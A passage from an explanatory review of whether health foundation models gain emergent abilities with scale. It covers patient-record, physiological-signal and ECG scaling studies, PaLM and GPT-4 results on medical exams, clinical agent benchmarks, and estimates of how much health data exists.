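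Comet's results resemble the gentle curve, and Comet-S was already well above chance on almost every task. Its closest to an absent ability was predicting acute pancreatitis, a sudden inflammation of the pancreas. Comet-S scored 0.526, barely better than guessing, and the larger models scored 0.557 and 0.594, so a weak ability improved slowly. Because the 78 tasks include hardly any that a 62-million-parameter model can't do at all, Comet's results can't establish what happens to such abilities as models grow.

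If individual tasks jumped, they would do so at different losses, so an average over many tasks would still rise smoothly, as it did for Li's questions about obscure facts. Waxler and colleagues' overview of the 78 tasks reports the median for each category, which would hide a jump on one task. Their tables of individual scores are therefore better evidence for gradual progress than the overview.

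To test whether the curves could forecast performance, Waxler and colleagues fitted them without Comet-L and then compared its scores with the curves' predictions. Comet-L used 60 times the compute of Comet-M, whereas Snell and colleagues' forecasts for language models covered an increase of at most 4.3 times. Waxler and colleagues plot the comparison but give no figure for the size of the error. They also placed Comet-L on the curve using the loss it actually reached. A developer who had not yet trained the model would have to forecast the loss too, which would add error.

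The upper end of the curve is also uncertain. Waxler and colleagues report that performance on most tasks had not yet levelled off, which they take as a sign that larger models will do better still. But points from the lower and middle parts of an S-curve fit a range of maximum scores almost equally well. Curves that level off at 0.80 and 0.90, for example, can look the same until a model gets close to the top.

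A cruder check using the published scores is to draw a straight line through the scores of Comet-S and Comet-M against the logarithm of compute and extend it to Comet-L. For readmission, the line predicts 0.779, and Comet-L scored 0.770. On all 14 diabetes tasks, Comet-L fell below the line, by 0.04 on average. Across the 32 diabetes, hypertension and hyperlipidaemia tasks, it scored above the line on nine, and on seven of those by less than 0.04. The two larger gaps, of 0.05 and 0.08, were both on stroke predictions where Comet-M scored below Comet-S, so the line sloped downwards. These forecasts are unreliable because the two points are close together, and extending the line to Comet-L more than triples small errors in either one. Still, an abrupt gain should have put Comet-L well above the line on many tasks, and on most it scored below.

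Like the early GPT-3 plots, these checks have a gap between model sizes. Waxler and colleagues trained no model for these tests between 119 million and 1 billion parameters, so they could have missed a jump followed by a plateau in that range. They also report only one model of each size, so their results don't show the differences between seeds that Zhao and colleagues found.

### A forecast with a measured error

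A forecast of the same kind, with a figure for its error, comes from a different sort of health data. Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Scaling Compute-Optimal Physiological Waveform Foundation Models*, trained more than a hundred models on the continuous signals that monitors record in intensive care. The models learned by filling in hidden stretches of the signal. The researchers then froze each one and trained a simple classifier on its output to predict eight outcomes, including sepsis, death and kidney injury. They measured the ranking error, which is 1 minus the AUROC, and fitted this formula:

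ranking error = 1 / (2 + P^0.296 / (A × N^−0.513 + B × D^−0.050))

Here P is the number of labelled patients per task, N is the number of parameters, D is the hours of signal the model trained on, and A and B are constants. If the model and its classifier have learned nothing, the fraction inside the brackets is close to zero and the error is 1/2, the same as guessing. Increasing P, N or D lowers the error.

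Li and colleagues fitted the formula to models with 20 million to 720 million parameters and used it to predict the results of one with 2.1 billion. Over 20 combinations of training time and labelled patients, its predictions were off by 0.9 percentage points on average. However, model size has little effect in the formula. With 1.6 million hours of signal and about 4,000 labelled patients, going from 720 million to 2.1 billion parameters should lower the ranking error by only about 0.1 points, and going from 20 million to 2.1 billion should lower it by about 1.3. The forecast therefore rules out a leap of several points at the largest size, but it is too imprecise to confirm the small improvement that the formula predicts.

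### Comet's compute beside the language-model thresholds

Comet-L's training used 1.4 × 10^22 operations, slightly fewer than the 2.3 × 10^22 or so at which GPT-3 began to add three-digit numbers. The models that van Adrichem and colleagues studied started to solve school mathematics problems at about 10^22, and GPT-3 rose above chance on the MMLU exam only in its largest version, at about 3 × 10^23. These thresholds do not show that another tenfold increase would give Comet new abilities.

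Comet's training compute is hard to compare with the thresholds reported for language models. Those thresholds have themselves shifted, as Gemma 3's MMLU score showed. Waxler and colleagues also counted compute differently, using a method from Google's PaLM that includes the compute used by attention over long inputs, and Comet reads up to 8,192 tokens at a time. The simpler rule behind the GPT-3 figures gives about 1.0 × 10^22 FLOPs for Comet-L.

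Language models also use their compute to train on a huge variety of text, whereas Comet-L used its compute to go over the same records a dozen times. Loss is not a common scale either, because Du and colleagues' tipping point applies only to the text they used, and Comet predicts diagnoses and time gaps.

The tasks also differ. Arithmetic makes up a tiny part of a language model's training data, whereas Comet is trained to predict tokens for admissions, diagnoses and laboratory results. If predicting readmission has a threshold, Comet-S had passed it with 6.7 × 10^19 training operations, about 350 times fewer than GPT-3 needed for addition.

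### Other models of patient records

Comet is a single model family from one company, whose database is open only to contributing health systems. Other groups have studied scaling with their own records and mostly found gradual gains, but their findings differ on how far those gains go.

Sun, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management*, combined the records of about 3 million people in Taiwan and 2 million in the United States. The two countries use different codes, so the researchers translated both into a common set, partly with a language model. They ran the same kind of fixed-compute experiment as Waxler and colleagues and obtained exponents of 0.34 for model size and 0.69 for training tokens. These exponents imply that most extra compute should go to data, whereas Comet's formulas divide it equally between model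 size and data. The table shows what each study's exponents imply for ten times the compute.

| Study | Growth in model size | Growth in training data |
|---|---|---|
| Language models (Chinchilla) | 3.1-fold | 3.2-fold |
| Comet (Waxler and colleagues) | 3.3-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Taiwan and US records (Sun and colleagues) | 2.2-fold | 4.9-fold |
| Intensive-care signals (Li and colleagues) | 1.2-fold | 8.2-fold |

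The two patient-record studies also differ in the number of tokens per parameter. Sun and colleagues give 2 × 10^20 operations as the right training budget for a model with a billion parameters, which works out to about 33 tokens per parameter. Comet-L had 1,700. Differences in how the studies encode records may explain part of the gap. Sun and colleagues give each event a single token from a vocabulary of more than 225,000, while Comet uses up to three tokens from a vocabulary of about 7,000 for a diagnosis or drug, so each of Sun's tokens carries more information. Models with the same number of parameters are therefore not equivalent across studies, and a threshold found in one could not be applied to another by matching parameter counts.

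Sun and colleagues trained versions with up to 2.4 billion parameters, fine-tuned them on labelled patients and predicted 11 cancers and cardiovascular diseases a year ahead. On the US patients, average AUROC rose from 0.901 at 160 million parameters to 0.915 at 1 billion and 0.922 at 2.4 billion, and PR-AUC rose from 0.313 to 0.342 and 0.353. On the Taiwanese patients, PR-AUC rose from 0.715 to 0.749 and 0.757, but AUROC stayed at 0.95 throughout. For colorectal cancer in Taiwan, AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.907 while PR-AUC rose from 0.574 to 0.636. None of these changes resembles a sudden jump in ability. The researchers wrote that emergent capabilities "need further study". Their experiment could not have shown whether such capabilities appear, because every model had labelled examples to learn from and the smallest already did well.

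In *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction* (2026), Gao, Rajamohan and colleagues at New York University tested a wider range of model sizes, from 0.69 million to 849 million parameters, on a much smaller set of records, from about 1.3 million patients. Their model, RAVEN, predicts all the events of a patient's next visit in one step instead of token by token. They then used it, without further training, to predict who would develop each of seven diseases within five years.

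Most of the improvement came among the smallest models, with average AUROC rising from 0.706 to 0.748 between 0.69 million and 2.81 million parameters. It then levelled off, and slipped for models larger than 144 million. If performance on these tasks rises steeply anywhere, it does so at sizes far below the smallest Comet. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting, in which a large model trained repeatedly on the same few records learns their peculiarities. Scores kept improving with more patients.

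*A Nationwide Japanese Medical Claims Foundation Model* (2026) found that pretraining loss fell steadily as the models grew, but the best model size for predicting patients' outcomes varied from task to task. This limits Waxler and colleagues' claim that lower loss reliably brings better clinical scores, because performance on some tasks stopped improving while the loss was still falling.

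## The case that new medical abilities come with larger models

Comet's results don't settle whether larger health models gain abilities that small ones lack. One argument that they do is that general language models went from guessing on medical exam questions to passing the exams within a few years. Another is that some developers of biomedical models report a new ability at the largest size.

Checking such claims against Wei and colleagues' strict definition of emergence requires knowing how many model sizes the researchers compared, what measure they used, how many times they trained each model, and whether the training text already contained the answers.

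### Medical exams from PaLM to GPT-4

The best evidence comes from PaLM, which Google trained in three sizes. In *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge*, Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2022) tested all three on MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and on MedMCQA, which uses questions from Indian medical entrance exams. They also used PubMedQA, in which the model reads the abstract of a research paper and answers a question about it with yes, no or maybe. They ran the same tests on Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM trained further to follow instructions. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly when given three or five solved examples first.

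| Test | Score from guessing | Model | 8 billion parameters | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 25 | PaLM | 25.7 | 40.9 | 58.9 |
| MedQA | 25 | Flan-PaLM | 35.4 | 46.1 | 60.3 |
| MedMCQA | 25 | PaLM | 26.7 | 43.4 | 54.5 |
| MedMCQA | 25 | Flan-PaLM | 34.5 | 46.2 | 56.5 |
| PubMedQA | 33 | PaLM | 34.0 | 57.8 | 55.0 |
| PubMedQA | 33 | Flan-PaLM | 67.6 | 77.2 | 79.0 |

The smallest PaLM model answered about 26% of MedQA questions correctly, when guessing would get 25%. The largest came close to the roughly 60% needed to pass the US medical licensing exam. Singhal and colleagues wrote that strong medical question answering "may be an emergent ability" of language models when combined with effective instruction tuning.

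The smallest PaLM lacked the ability, but the largest model's score was predictable from those of the two smaller ones. MedQA accuracy rose by 17 points per tenfold increase in parameters between the 8-billion and 62-billion-parameter models, and by 19 between the 62-billion model and the largest. A straight line through the two smaller models' scores, plotted against the logarithm of size, predicts 57.0% for the largest, or 24 fewer correct answers than it gave. On MedMCQA, the same method predicts 61%, more than PaLM achieved. The strict definition of emergence therefore fits only the first increase in size, because nobody could have predicted the 62-billion model's score from the 8-billion model's. Google trained no PaLM between those two sizes, so that rise may have been gradual too.

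The 8-billion-parameter model's apparent lack of medical knowledge was partly due to its training. Instruction training doubled its PubMedQA score, to well above that of the 540-billion-parameter PaLM without such training. Much smaller specialised models also did well. On MedQA, PubMedGPT, which has 2.7 billion parameters and was trained only on biomedical articles, scored 50.3%, and DRAGON, with 360 million parameters, scored 47.5%. Both beat the 62-billion-parameter PaLM.

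The exam questions could have been in PaLM's training text. Singhal and colleagues cite an earlier check by PaLM's developers, who compared tests that partly appeared in the training text with cleaned versions of the same tests. The 540-billion-parameter model's lead over the 8-billion-parameter one was similar on both, so memorised questions alone can't explain the gains from size. The training text would still have contained the medical knowledge behind the answers, since textbooks, articles and health websites are full of it. Rogers and Luccioni question one sense of "emergent", an ability that the training data did not cover, and PaLM's exam results are not emergent in that sense.

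Size alone did not make a model good at answering patients' questions. Singhal and colleagues asked clinicians to judge written answers to 140 questions that members of the public might ask, such as whether ear pain is serious. The clinicians judged that 61.9% of the largest Flan-PaLM's answers agreed with scientific consensus, compared with 92.9% of answers by other clinicians, and that 29.7% of the model's answers could lead to harm. The researchers then used 40 example answers to train a short prefix that the model reads before each question, leaving its parameters unchanged. The resulting system, Med-PaLM, agreed with the consensus in about 93% of its answers, and the share of potentially harmful answers fell to about 6%. The share with inappropriate or incorrect content rose from 16.1% to 18.7%, perhaps because the answers were longer. Only one clinician rated each answer, so the exact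 percentages are uncertain, but the improvement is far too large for that to explain it.

The way the model was questioned also affected its exam scores. Chain-of-thought prompting, one of Wei's examples of an emergent method, did not change the largest Flan-PaLM's MedQA score of 60.3%. Taking the most common answer from 11 sampled chains of thought raised the score to 67.6%. Judging by the trend in the table, the same gain from size alone would require a model more than twice as large.

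GPT-4's results in 2023 look more like a jump. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, Nori, King and colleagues (2023) tested it on official practice material for the three parts of the US licensing exam. It scored 86.65% on the larger set, and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored 53.61%. The pass mark lies between the two scores, so the change looks even sharper when scored as pass or fail. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size or how much text it was trained on, though both were reportedly much larger than for GPT-3.5. Two models of unknown size can't show a trend, and nobody outside the company can tell how much of the gain came from scale.

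Training after the main run can also change a model's scores by several points without changing its size. *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023), which introduced Google's Med-PaLM 2, reports MedQA scores of 81.4% for GPT-4, 86.1% for GPT-4-base (a version OpenAI did not release as a product) and 86.5% for Med-PaLM 2.

Exam questions are also easier than they look. About one in seven of the questions in Nori and colleagues' larger set referred to a picture or chart, which the text-only GPT-4 they tested could not see. It still answered 70% of them correctly. In one case it diagnosed the cause of a man's heartburn without the photograph of his oesophagus, explaining that the written history pointed to the most common cause. That is a reasonable inference, but a high score on such questions is not evidence that a model can interpret the images. Gu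 (2025) found the same behaviour in GPT-5, which also sometimes changed its answer when the options were reordered.

Concern about leaked test questions has grown as models have improved. Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering* describes a dispute over a 2026 comparison in which general models such as Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 beat specialist medical tools on popular tests. OpenEvidence, which makes one of the tools, replied that the general models had already been exposed to the test questions. If so, part of the improvement since PaLM could come from memorization, and PaLM's check for leaks can't rule this out for later models.

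### Tests closer to clinical work

Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026) warns that many claims of "superhuman" medical performance rest on narrow tests that leave out the uncertainty and missing information of everyday care. Scores are much lower on tests that include them. Medical Economics (2026) reports scores of about 92% on medical exams but 44.8% on BRIDGE, a set of tasks that use text from health records, case reports and consultations.

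*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative of the newer tests for the question of scale, because its developers publish their scoring rules in detail. It turns 100 real consultations between family doctors and specialists into tasks for AI agents, which are language models that work through a problem by calling software tools. In one task, a patient with adrenal insufficiency (too little cortisol) writes to say that their fatigue is getting worse. The agent has to find the current hydrocortisone dose and recent laboratory results, decide whether the dose is adequate, propose a new one, order a referral to a cardiologist and write a plan. Each task has between five and nine checkpoints, and an agent passes only if it meets all of them. In a published attempt at the adrenal task, Claude Opus 4.6 met two of the six checkpoints and failed, as it would have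 if it had met five.

This is a threshold measure, like exact match on a long sum, and the same arithmetic applies. The last column of the table gives the per-checkpoint success rate that would produce each model's score if every task had seven independent checkpoints.

| Model | Tasks passed in a single attempt | Tasks passed in all three attempts | Implied success per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
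| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 28% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.7% | 18% | 85% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.7% | 13% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 18.7% | 6% | 79% |
| Grok-4.20 | 5.3% | 1% | 66% |

From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the share of tasks passed rose by two-thirds, but the estimated success rate per checkpoint, assuming checkpoints are independent, rose only from 83% to 90%. As with arithmetic, the share of tasks passed matters more to users, while the per-checkpoint rate matters more to forecasters. The independence assumption is rough, because an agent that misses a laboratory result will probably also misjudge the dose.

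GPT-5.5's pass rate also differs widely between tasks. If all tasks were equally hard, it would pass only about 10% of them on all three attempts. It passed 28%, so it can do some tasks reliably and others hardly ever. The attempts all used the same trained model, so they don't show whether another training run would have produced the same abilities.

Other tests from 2026 also show that clinical work is much harder for models than exams. In *ClinEnv*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had seven models play the attending physician for real hospital admissions. At each stage the model had to question four other AI agents for information before choosing drugs, procedures and diagnoses. The best model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.31. A model that makes ten decisions, three of which match the ten that the real doctors made, would score 0.30. Some of the mismatches may have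 been reasonable alternatives, which this scoring doesn't credit. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) tested models in conversations that combined vague requests from doctors, unclear answers from patients and searches of the record. It found that even the strongest models were far from reliable and attributed the difficulty to interaction and coordination.

Low scores like these are compatible with either view of emergence. Someone who expects jumps can argue that models are now at the stage with long clinical tasks that they had reached with exam questions in 2021, and that scores will still rise sharply. The tests cover models from the first half of 2026 or earlier, so the results are somewhat out of date. But the tests can't show what extra scale contributes, because they compare products from different companies, most of them of undisclosed size.

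### Language models as readers of patient records

A general language model might apply abilities it learned from ordinary text to patient records. Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models are powerful electronic health record encoders*, tested this on 6,739 patients from Stanford's hospitals. They wrote out the codes in each record as a plain list in words, such as the name of a diagnosis or a laboratory test with its value, keeping only the latest occurrence of each. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, converted the list into a row of numbers called an embedding. A simple classifier then learned to use the embeddings to predict 15 outcomes, including readmission, abnormal laboratory results and new diagnoses.

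The language model matched CLMBR-T-Base, a patient-record model with 141 million parameters that Stanford researchers trained on the records of 2.57 million patients. Both reached an average AUROC of 0.769. This is impressive for the language model, because CLMBR-T-Base was trained on records from the same hospital system as the test patients, though from different patients. Joining the two embeddings raised the score to 0.788, so each held predictive information that the other lacked.

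The language model took almost 22 hours to process the whole benchmark, while CLMBR-T-Base took six minutes. Hegselmann and colleagues also tested a method that needed even less computing. They counted how often each code appeared in a record and gave the counts to a standard decision-tree program, which scored 0.777, slightly better than both models. The counts lost this advantage when labelled patients were scarce. With eight positive and eight negative examples per task, the language model significantly beat CLMBR-T-Base on four tasks and lost on one, according to their *Author Correction* (2026), which replaced wrong figures in the original article.

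The language model's clearest advantage was its ability to transfer to another health system. CLMBR-T-Base has a fixed vocabulary, which matched only 16% of the codes in UK Biobank, a large British research database. The language model can process any code that has a description in words. It scored 0.751 at predicting death, hospital admission and 23 diseases in UK Biobank, compared with 0.736 for CLMBR-T-Base. Its score fell to 0.743 when the researchers limited it to the codes CLMBR-T-Base could use, so about half of its lead came from the additional codes.

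Nobody designed Qwen3 to read hospital records, so this ability is emergent in the loose sense, but it doesn't meet the strict definition. Hegselmann and colleagues also tested versions with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, which scored 0.727 and 0.759. A straight line through those two scores against the logarithm of size predicts 0.771 for the largest model, almost exactly its actual score. The smallest model was already far above chance, and most of its weakness was in predicting laboratory results. Larger versions of BERT, an older type of language model, did worse than smaller ones.

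General training alone gave much weaker predictions. When the researchers asked a related model, Qwen3-8B, to answer yes or no about each outcome without training it on any labelled patients, the AUROC was 0.611. Two solved examples raised it to 0.636, and more examples didn't help further. Adding dates to the records didn't improve the embedding model's predictions, which suggests that it makes little use of the timing of events. Timing is central to how ETHOS and Comet represent a patient.

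### A cancer drug and a claim of emergence

The most explicit claim of emergence in biomedicine comes from Google and Yale. They built C2S-Scale 27B by further training Gemma 2, a general language model with 27 billion parameters, on "cell sentences." Yale University and Google's *C2S Scale Gemma 2 27B* describes these as lists of gene names ordered by how active each gene is in a single cell, so a language model can read a cell as text. According to *Cell2Sentence-Scale 27B*, a summary of the project's paper, the training data covered more than 50 million cells, along with biological articles.

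*How a Gemma model helped discover a new potential cancer therapy pathway* (Azizi and Perozzi, 2025) describes a search for drugs that could make tumours more visible to the immune system. Many tumours escape it because their cells display too few antigens, the protein fragments that immune cells recognise. Interferon, a signalling protein, prompts cells to display more, but some tumours have too little of it for this to have much effect. The researchers wanted a drug that would boost antigen display only where some interferon was already present. They had the model simulate more than 4,000 drugs in two settings, patient samples with low interferon signalling and isolated cells with no immune surroundings, and looked for drugs that worked only in the first. Azizi and Perozzi call the reasoning this required "an emergent capability of scale" because their smaller models could not detect the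 difference between the settings.

The model's most striking candidate was silmitasertib, which blocks an enzyme called CK2. In human neuroendocrine cells, a type absent from the model's training data, the drug alone had no effect on antigen display and a low dose of interferon alone had a modest effect. Together they increased antigen display by roughly 50%. Earlier research had linked CK2 to the immune system, but Azizi and Perozzi found no report that silmitasertib increases antigen display.

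The experiment is good evidence that this prediction was right in those cells. It doesn't test the claim about scale, which would require the smaller models' predictions for the same drugs. Azizi and Perozzi do not give the smaller models' sizes or scores, or the number of training runs. They report laboratory results for only one drug and do not say how many others they tried, so readers cannot work out how often the model is right. Between 10% and 30% of its candidates already had support in the literature, which is encouraging, but the figure means little unless readers know how many of 4,000 drugs chosen at random would have the same support.

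The screen could easily have made steady progress look like a sudden jump. Suppose three models of increasing size predict that a drug raises antigen display by 4%, 9% and 16% when interferon is present and by 3% when it is absent. If the screen selects drugs with a gap of at least 10 percentage points, it selects this drug only with the largest model, although the predicted gap grew steadily from 1 to 6 to 13 points. Azizi and Perozzi could check this by publishing each model's predicted gap for silmitasertib. They could also repeat the training with different seeds, as Zhao and colleagues did.

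Some of the needed knowledge may have come from Gemma 2's original training text. If that text covered CK2 and interferon separately, the model could have combined the two. The result would still be useful, but it would depend more on general text than on cell data. C2S-Scale is the one biomedical example here that might meet the strict definition, but the published evidence is a statement that smaller models failed, with no scores to support it.

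### Protein and sensor models

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that smaller models are now outperforming larger ones in molecular biology. MSAPairformer, a protein model with 111 million parameters, beat the previous leading methods on ProteinGym, a benchmark for predicting how mutations affect proteins. The report also cites GPN-Star, a genomics model with 200 million parameters. The models compared differ in design and training data, so a larger MSAPairformer might do better still. But the results weaken the case for expecting a new ability from size alone, since a developer who chose the largest available model would have got worse predictions.

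Katuwal, Koparkar and colleagues at Apple (2026) use "emergent" in a different sense in *Emergent Symbolic Structure in Health Foundation Models*. They studied three models trained on about 20 million minutes of unlabelled movement and pulse recordings from wearable sensors on about 172,000 people. They split each model's embeddings into separate directions, which they call symbols, and found that particular symbols were associated with particular health conditions or bodily characteristics. Some of these associations were the same across models of different designs, and across pulse and movement models. A classifier trained on one model's symbols kept more than 95% of its performance when applied to another's.

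This is closer to emergence as Krakauer and colleagues define it, provided the models use the symbols. The claim involves no comparison between model sizes, so it does not meet Wei and colleagues' definition.

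## Whether there is enough health data, and of the right kind

Language models could grow because the web supplied enough text to train them. Zhang and colleagues, who studied scaling on the MIMIC-IV hospital database, think the world's health systems produce a similar volume of records. If so, patient-record models could also grow much larger, and new abilities could appear as they do. Other researchers think usable records are too few or too repetitive for larger models to bring the gains they brought in language.

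### Where one hospital's records run out

Zhang and colleagues built timelines for 267,773 patients and trained models of 1 million to 982 million parameters on about 217,000 of them, which gave 267 million tokens. They tested the models zero-shot on predicting death in intensive care and readmission within 30 days of discharge, using 20 simulated timelines per case. The table shows the results for readmission.

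| Parameters | AUROC | PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.679 | 0.390 |
| 3 million | 0.704 | 0.426 |
| 6 million | 0.716 | 0.462 |
| 9 million | 0.740 | 0.498 |
| 28 million | 0.742 | 0.502 |
| 56 million to 256 million (three models) | 0.739 to 0.747 | 0.498 to 0.502 |

Zhang and colleagues report that performance improved up to 28 million parameters, but the 9-million-parameter model had already done as well, within the margin of error. The steepest rise came just before the plateau, with AUROC increasing by 0.024 between 6 and 9 million parameters, about as much as between 1 and 3 million. This is weak evidence of a jump, because the researchers report one model per size and gave the larger of these models more compute as well as more parameters.

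The researchers blame the plateau on a shortage of data. Models with 28 million parameters or more began to overfit, so the researchers stopped training each one when its loss on held-out patients started to rise. A model larger than 28 million parameters should train on more than 10 billion tokens, according to their scaling law. They call this over two orders of magnitude more than MIMIC-IV contains, but 10 billion is only about 37 times the dataset's 267 million tokens.

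The explanation is plausible. If it is right, training the same models on fewer patients should make the plateau start at a smaller model size, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this. Comet, which was trained on about 500 times as many tokens, provides an indirect check. Its readmission scores were still rising between 62 million and 1 billion parameters. But its patients and records also differ from those in MIMIC-IV, so the amount of data may not be the only reason for the different results.

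Real World Data Science's *From medical history to medical foresight* (2025) cites the MIMIC-IV result to argue that Britain should train its own model on National Health Service (NHS) records, since more data will probably produce a better model. Zhang and colleagues showed that models stop improving when data run short, but they did not measure how much a model improves when it gets more data.

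### Adding patients and adding heart recordings

In *Scaling laws for autoregressive foundation models on observational health event streams*, Fridgeirsson and Rijnbeek varied the amount of data, using the records of 2.9 million patients in IPCI, a Dutch general-practice database. Loss on held-out patients was still falling at the largest amount they tried. When they held compute fixed, enlarging the model alone did worse than balancing its size against the number of training tokens.

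Their loss was 2.19 for medical codes, 2.40 for time gaps and 3.87 for numeric values such as laboratory results. These figures correspond to typical probabilities of about 11%, 9% and 2% for the token that came next. A better model may improve most on numeric values, but some of the loss must reflect natural variation that no model could predict. Fridgeirsson and Rijnbeek tested no clinical tasks, so their results don't show whether the extra data would have helped a doctor.

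Electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, are the subject of a more thorough experiment. Earlier findings had conflicted. In one benchmark, a model with 3.8 million parameters matched or beat models more than 20 times its size, and in another study a 30-million-parameter model beat its 188-million-parameter sibling. Li, Bonassi and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?*, suspected that such comparisons mixed up the effects of size, design and training method. They trained more than 120 models, with 20,000 to 200 million parameters, on up to 2.3 million recordings, and fitted this formula to the loss:

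L(N, D) = E + A × N^(−α) + B × D^(−β)

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of recordings, A and B are constants, and E is the loss that would remain no matter how large N and D became. The exponents α and β measure how much model size and data help. A tenfold larger model halves the part of the loss that depends on model size if α is 0.3, but reduces it by only about a fifth if α is 0.1.

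The effect of model size depended on how the models learned. Models trained on labels for six heart abnormalities stopped improving beyond about 1 million parameters when tested on new recordings from the same source, though more training recordings still helped. Models trained without labels, for example by filling in hidden heartbeats, improved with both size and data, with no sign of levelling off.

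The gain from adding parameters also depended on a model's design. Among the models trained without labels, a transformer needed a 288-fold increase in parameters to improve as much as a convolutional network, an older design suited to repeating shapes, did with a tenfold increase. This helps explain how a compact model can beat a large one of another design. Still, the best model in the researchers' comparison of published ECG models across 10 datasets was the largest transformer trained without labels, which had 91 million parameters.

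Li, Bonassi and colleagues also measured how much progress on the training task improves detection of structural heart disease, a different task. For transformers trained without labels, halving the reducible part of the training loss cut the reducible loss on the new task by about 21%, compared with about 3% for those trained on labels. Training without labels was therefore much better preparation for a task the models weren't trained on, but the benefit accumulated slowly.

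### How large a model the world's records could train

A rough calculation gives an idea of the limit. It is a back-of-the-envelope estimate, not a published result. Comet's records hold 151 billion tokens for 118 million patients, or about 1,280 each. If all 8.2 billion people alive had records of that length, the total would be

8.2 × 10^9 × 1,280 ≈ 10^13 tokens

At the 1,000 tokens per parameter that Waxler and colleagues recommend, this much data would be enough to train a model with about 10 billion parameters, ten times as many as Comet-L. By the simple rule behind the GPT-3 figures, one pass through the data would take about 6.6 × 10^23 operations, slightly more than Gopher's training took.

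In practice, the limit is much lower. Waxler and colleagues chose patients who saw doctors regularly in a rich country, and most of the world's people have thinner records or none. Records also vary widely in length, and in MIMIC-IV the average training timeline has 1,227 tokens but half of the patients have 308 or fewer. No one can train on everybody's records at once, either. TriNetX Dataworks, the commercial database behind *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records* (2026), covers about 75 million patients. Cosmos, the source of Comet's data, covers more than 300 million. At 1,280 tokens per patient, Cosmos would supply one training pass for a model of only about 380 million parameters, which is smaller than Comet-L.

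Epic's model could be larger because the researchers trained it on the same records more than 12 times. If training on the world's records a dozen times also worked, the limit on model size would rise to more than 100 billion parameters. Results from MIMIC-IV give some support for this. The 9-million-parameter model outperformed the smaller ones, even though it would need about 34 passes through the data to reach 1,000 tokens per parameter. But MIMIC-IV models larger than that did no better, so repeating data helps only up to a point.

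The ratio of tokens to parameters is the least certain figure in the calculation. Sun and colleagues' results for patients in Taiwan and the United States imply about 33 tokens per parameter, with one token for each event. At that ratio, and with Comet's figure of about 975 events per patient, the world's records would support roughly 240 billion parameters in a single pass. Estimates for the whole world therefore range from 10 billion to hundreds of billions of parameters, mainly because of a disagreement about how to train these models.

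Richer records would also raise the limit. *Simulating clinical interventions with a generative multimodal model of human physiology* (2026) describes HealthFormer, a model trained on 667 kinds of measurement from 15,319 people, with an average of 4,192 tokens per person. The same method yields only about 72 tokens per person from UK Biobank, a study of half a million people. If everyone in the world had 4,192 tokens, the total would be about three times the Comet-based estimate.

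Doctors' notes, scans and genomes would add far more raw data, but less useful information than their volume suggests. A genome has about three billion letters, and any two people share about 99.9% of them. The ratio of 1,000 tokens per parameter comes from coded events and may not hold for other data. Under Li, Peng and colleagues' scaling law for intensive-care signals, most extra compute goes into data, so even a very large store of signals would not justify a very large model.

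### Repetitive records and rare events

The total number of tokens is a poor guide to how many examples a model gets of any particular thing. *High-Fidelity Longitudinal Patient Simulation Using Real-World Data* (2026) describes a model with a vocabulary of 16,583 entries. Of these, 1,334 diagnosis codes, 293 medication codes and 123 laboratory tests made up 90% of the events in their respective categories. Those 1,750 entries are about a tenth of the vocabulary, and thousands of rarer codes make up the remaining 10% of events in those categories.

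If a disease affects one person in 100,000, and one in 20 of those patients takes a certain drug, MIMIC-IV would contain two or three people with the disease and probably nobody who takes the drug. Comet's 118 million patients would include about 1,180 with the disease and 59 who take the drug. Only about 4,100 people in the whole world would take it. Even a very large model can hardly learn how the drug affects these patients from 59 people's records, unless it can infer this from similar drugs and diseases.

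Adding more records of the same kind would raise the number of such patients but not their share of the data. Zhao and colleagues' experiment with exam questions suggests that this share can determine whether a model gains a skill. Developers can raise the share by showing the model these patients more often, although a model that sees 59 records thousands of times may just memorise them.

Much of the remaining data is repetition within each patient's record, because doctors enter a chronic disease again at later visits. *Foundation Models for Clinical Records at Health System Scale* warns that this can inflate a model's scores if researchers don't separate new diseases from repeated codes. For example, if 90 of every 100 diabetes codes belong to patients already known to have diabetes, a model that only copies codes from the last visit will predict those 90 and miss all 10 new cases.

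### The argument for training on outcomes

In *Discriminative Representation Learning for Clinical Prediction*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) question whether health models need large-scale pretraining. They describe health data as low-entropy, meaning that the records are fairly predictable and vary in a limited number of ways, only a few of which relate to whether a patient will die or return to hospital. They argue that a model trained to predict every event uses much of its capacity on details that don't matter, such as when routine tests take place, and that researchers who have enough patients with known outcomes should train on those outcomes directly.

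The argument rests partly on a theorem from information theory:

I(h(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

X is the patient's record, Y is the outcome, h(X) is the model's internal summary of the record, and I is the amount of information one thing gives about another. By the theorem, no summary can hold more information about the outcome than the record does. A summary can hold a lot of information about the record but very little about the outcome.

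Zhang, Fan and colleagues compared methods of training models to predict death in hospital, readmission and sudden deterioration within 48 hours, using models with about 35 million parameters each. A model trained only on labelled patients reached an AUROC of 0.859, compared with 0.851 for one that first learned to predict the next event and then trained further on labelled patients. The researchers' own method reached 0.878 by adding a training term that rewards the model for keeping patients with and without the outcome far apart in its internal summaries.

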